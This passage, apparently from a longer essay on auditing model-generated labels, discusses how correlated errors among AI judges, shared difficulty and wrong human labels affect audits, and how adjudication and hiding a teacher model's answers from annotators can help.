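The whole nine-judge panel was wrong on 5.1% of the items, where independent errors would produce less than one such item. Choosing judges from different companies helped in SynthAVE, where the correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, but it made almost no difference among Hossain and colleagues' frontier models. The correlation between their frontier models and their small open-weight models was only 0.07, but the small models were much less accurate, and a panel mixing the two groups did slightly worse than the three frontier judges from different companies (91.5% against 93.3%).

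These correlations don't show why models err together. Suppose half of all questions are easy and each model gets 98% of them right, while the other half are hard and each model gets 60% right. Even if the models' errors are independent within each half, their errors over the whole set have a correlation of 0.22. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) repeated the leaderboard analysis with a statistical model that includes each question's difficulty. (Nikhil Garg also co-wrote Kim and colleagues' paper.) Much of the excess correlation disappeared, and some became slightly negative.

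That doesn't prove the models are independent. Researchers have to estimate a question's difficulty from the models' own answers, so a mistake common to all of them makes the question look hard. When Jo and colleagues included only OpenAI's models, the correlation vanished, and it returned as they added other companies' models. They conclude that some excess similarity remains on the Hugging Face leaderboard, but leave open whether any remains on HELM. Hossain and colleagues also adjusted for difficulty, which they measured with their small models. The correlation among frontier models barely changed on one dataset (0.465 to 0.467) and fell from 0.42 to 0.38 on another.

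For an audit, why two models make the same error matters less than that they both make it. If the teacher and a second model mislabel the same joke because it is hard, the second model still doesn't catch the teacher's error.

Asking a model to be more careful doesn't seem to help much without new information. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) studied medical questions on which eight candidate answers agreed. On three benchmarks, 13% to 22% of these unanimous answers were wrong, and 79% were wrong on a fourth, much harder benchmark. Telling the model to play devil's advocate changed none of 746 unanimous votes. Giving it retrieved evidence against its answer overturned 14.0% to 26.5% of the wrong votes and 3.3% to 5.5% of the right ones. Retrieving counterevidence is therefore a useful way to pick cases for review, but it left most of the wrong votes unchanged.

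### How reliable are the human labels?

An audit counts a shared error when a person contradicts both models, but sometimes the person is wrong. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average in ten widely used test sets. They used models to flag doubtful labels, showed each flagged case to five workers, and counted the label as an error if fewer than three supported it. The rate was 0.15% for MNIST's digits and about 6% for ImageNet. These are lower bounds, because the method can't flag a wrong label that the models also predict.

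If annotators mislabeled 3% of cases at random at round 4 of the invented loop, they would measure the student's error as 7.4% when it is 4.7%. In the agreement set, 39% of the apparent errors would be the annotators' own mistakes, so engineers who searched those cases for a blind spot would spend much of their time on examples that both models got right.

Wrong labels also affect the evidence on whether models err together. If two judges make independent errors on 5% of cases but 3% of the answer key is wrong, their measured errors have a correlation of 0.33, because where the key is wrong, both judges are usually marked wrong for correct answers. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10% of the reference labels hardly changed the correlation, but they tested only the ten small judges, whose own errors were far more common. A few wrong labels could matter much more for judges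 that are over 90% accurate. Wrong labels don't explain every result, though. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured correlations of 0.64 to 0.67 between 15 small models' errors in numerical estimates, after limiting the influence of extreme values. It flagged 5.5% of the answer key as doubtful, and removing those items changed the models' average errors only slightly.

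An audit can't correct some contested labels because they have no right answer. When Northcutt and colleagues checked IMDB film reviews, they counted 725 labels as errors, but a majority of the five workers agreed on a replacement for only 173. Many of the other 552 reviews were probably mixed, so marking a model wrong for choosing either label would be misleading.

*Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026) had three language models diagnose why pupils were struggling in 100 maths tutoring dialogues. The models agreed with each other much more (kappa 0.755 to 0.781) than with labels that two people had settled by adjudication (0.524 to 0.597). The paper attributes this to shared bias. But the two people had agreed with each other at only about 0.59 before adjudication, which is close to the models' agreement with the final labels. Some of the gap could therefore come from unclear cases, though the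 high agreement between the models is still no evidence that they were right.

A majority vote among annotators removes scattered mistakes, as it does among teachers, but it helps much less on hard cases, where missing context, unfamiliar language and vague policies are more likely to confuse people as well as models. If each annotator is independently wrong 30% of the time, a majority of three is wrong 22% of the time and a majority of five 16%. If 60% of annotators misread a new slang term, a majority of three is wrong 65% of the time, so adding votes makes the label worse.

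Adjudication can fix errors that voting can't. Someone who knows the policy reads the case and the annotators' reasons, looks up any unfamiliar slang, and decides. Engineers can save money by adjudicating mainly the cases where the first label contradicts both models, but they should include some random cases where it agrees with them, since a careless label can hide an error the models share. If informed people still disagree, the audit should record the disagreement and report those cases separately from clear errors.

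Hiding the teacher's answers from annotators matters only if people tend to accept them. In Northcutt and colleagues' study, workers saw the model's suggested label as one of the options, alongside examples of that class. No comparison group worked without the suggestion, so the study can't show how much it influenced them. Engineers can measure the effect by mixing teacher errors that adjudicators have already confirmed with cases the teacher got right, then showing the teacher's answers to half of a new group of annotators. If annotators choose the teacher's wrong answer 10% of the time without seeing it and 30% when they see it, about 60 known errors in each condition give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.
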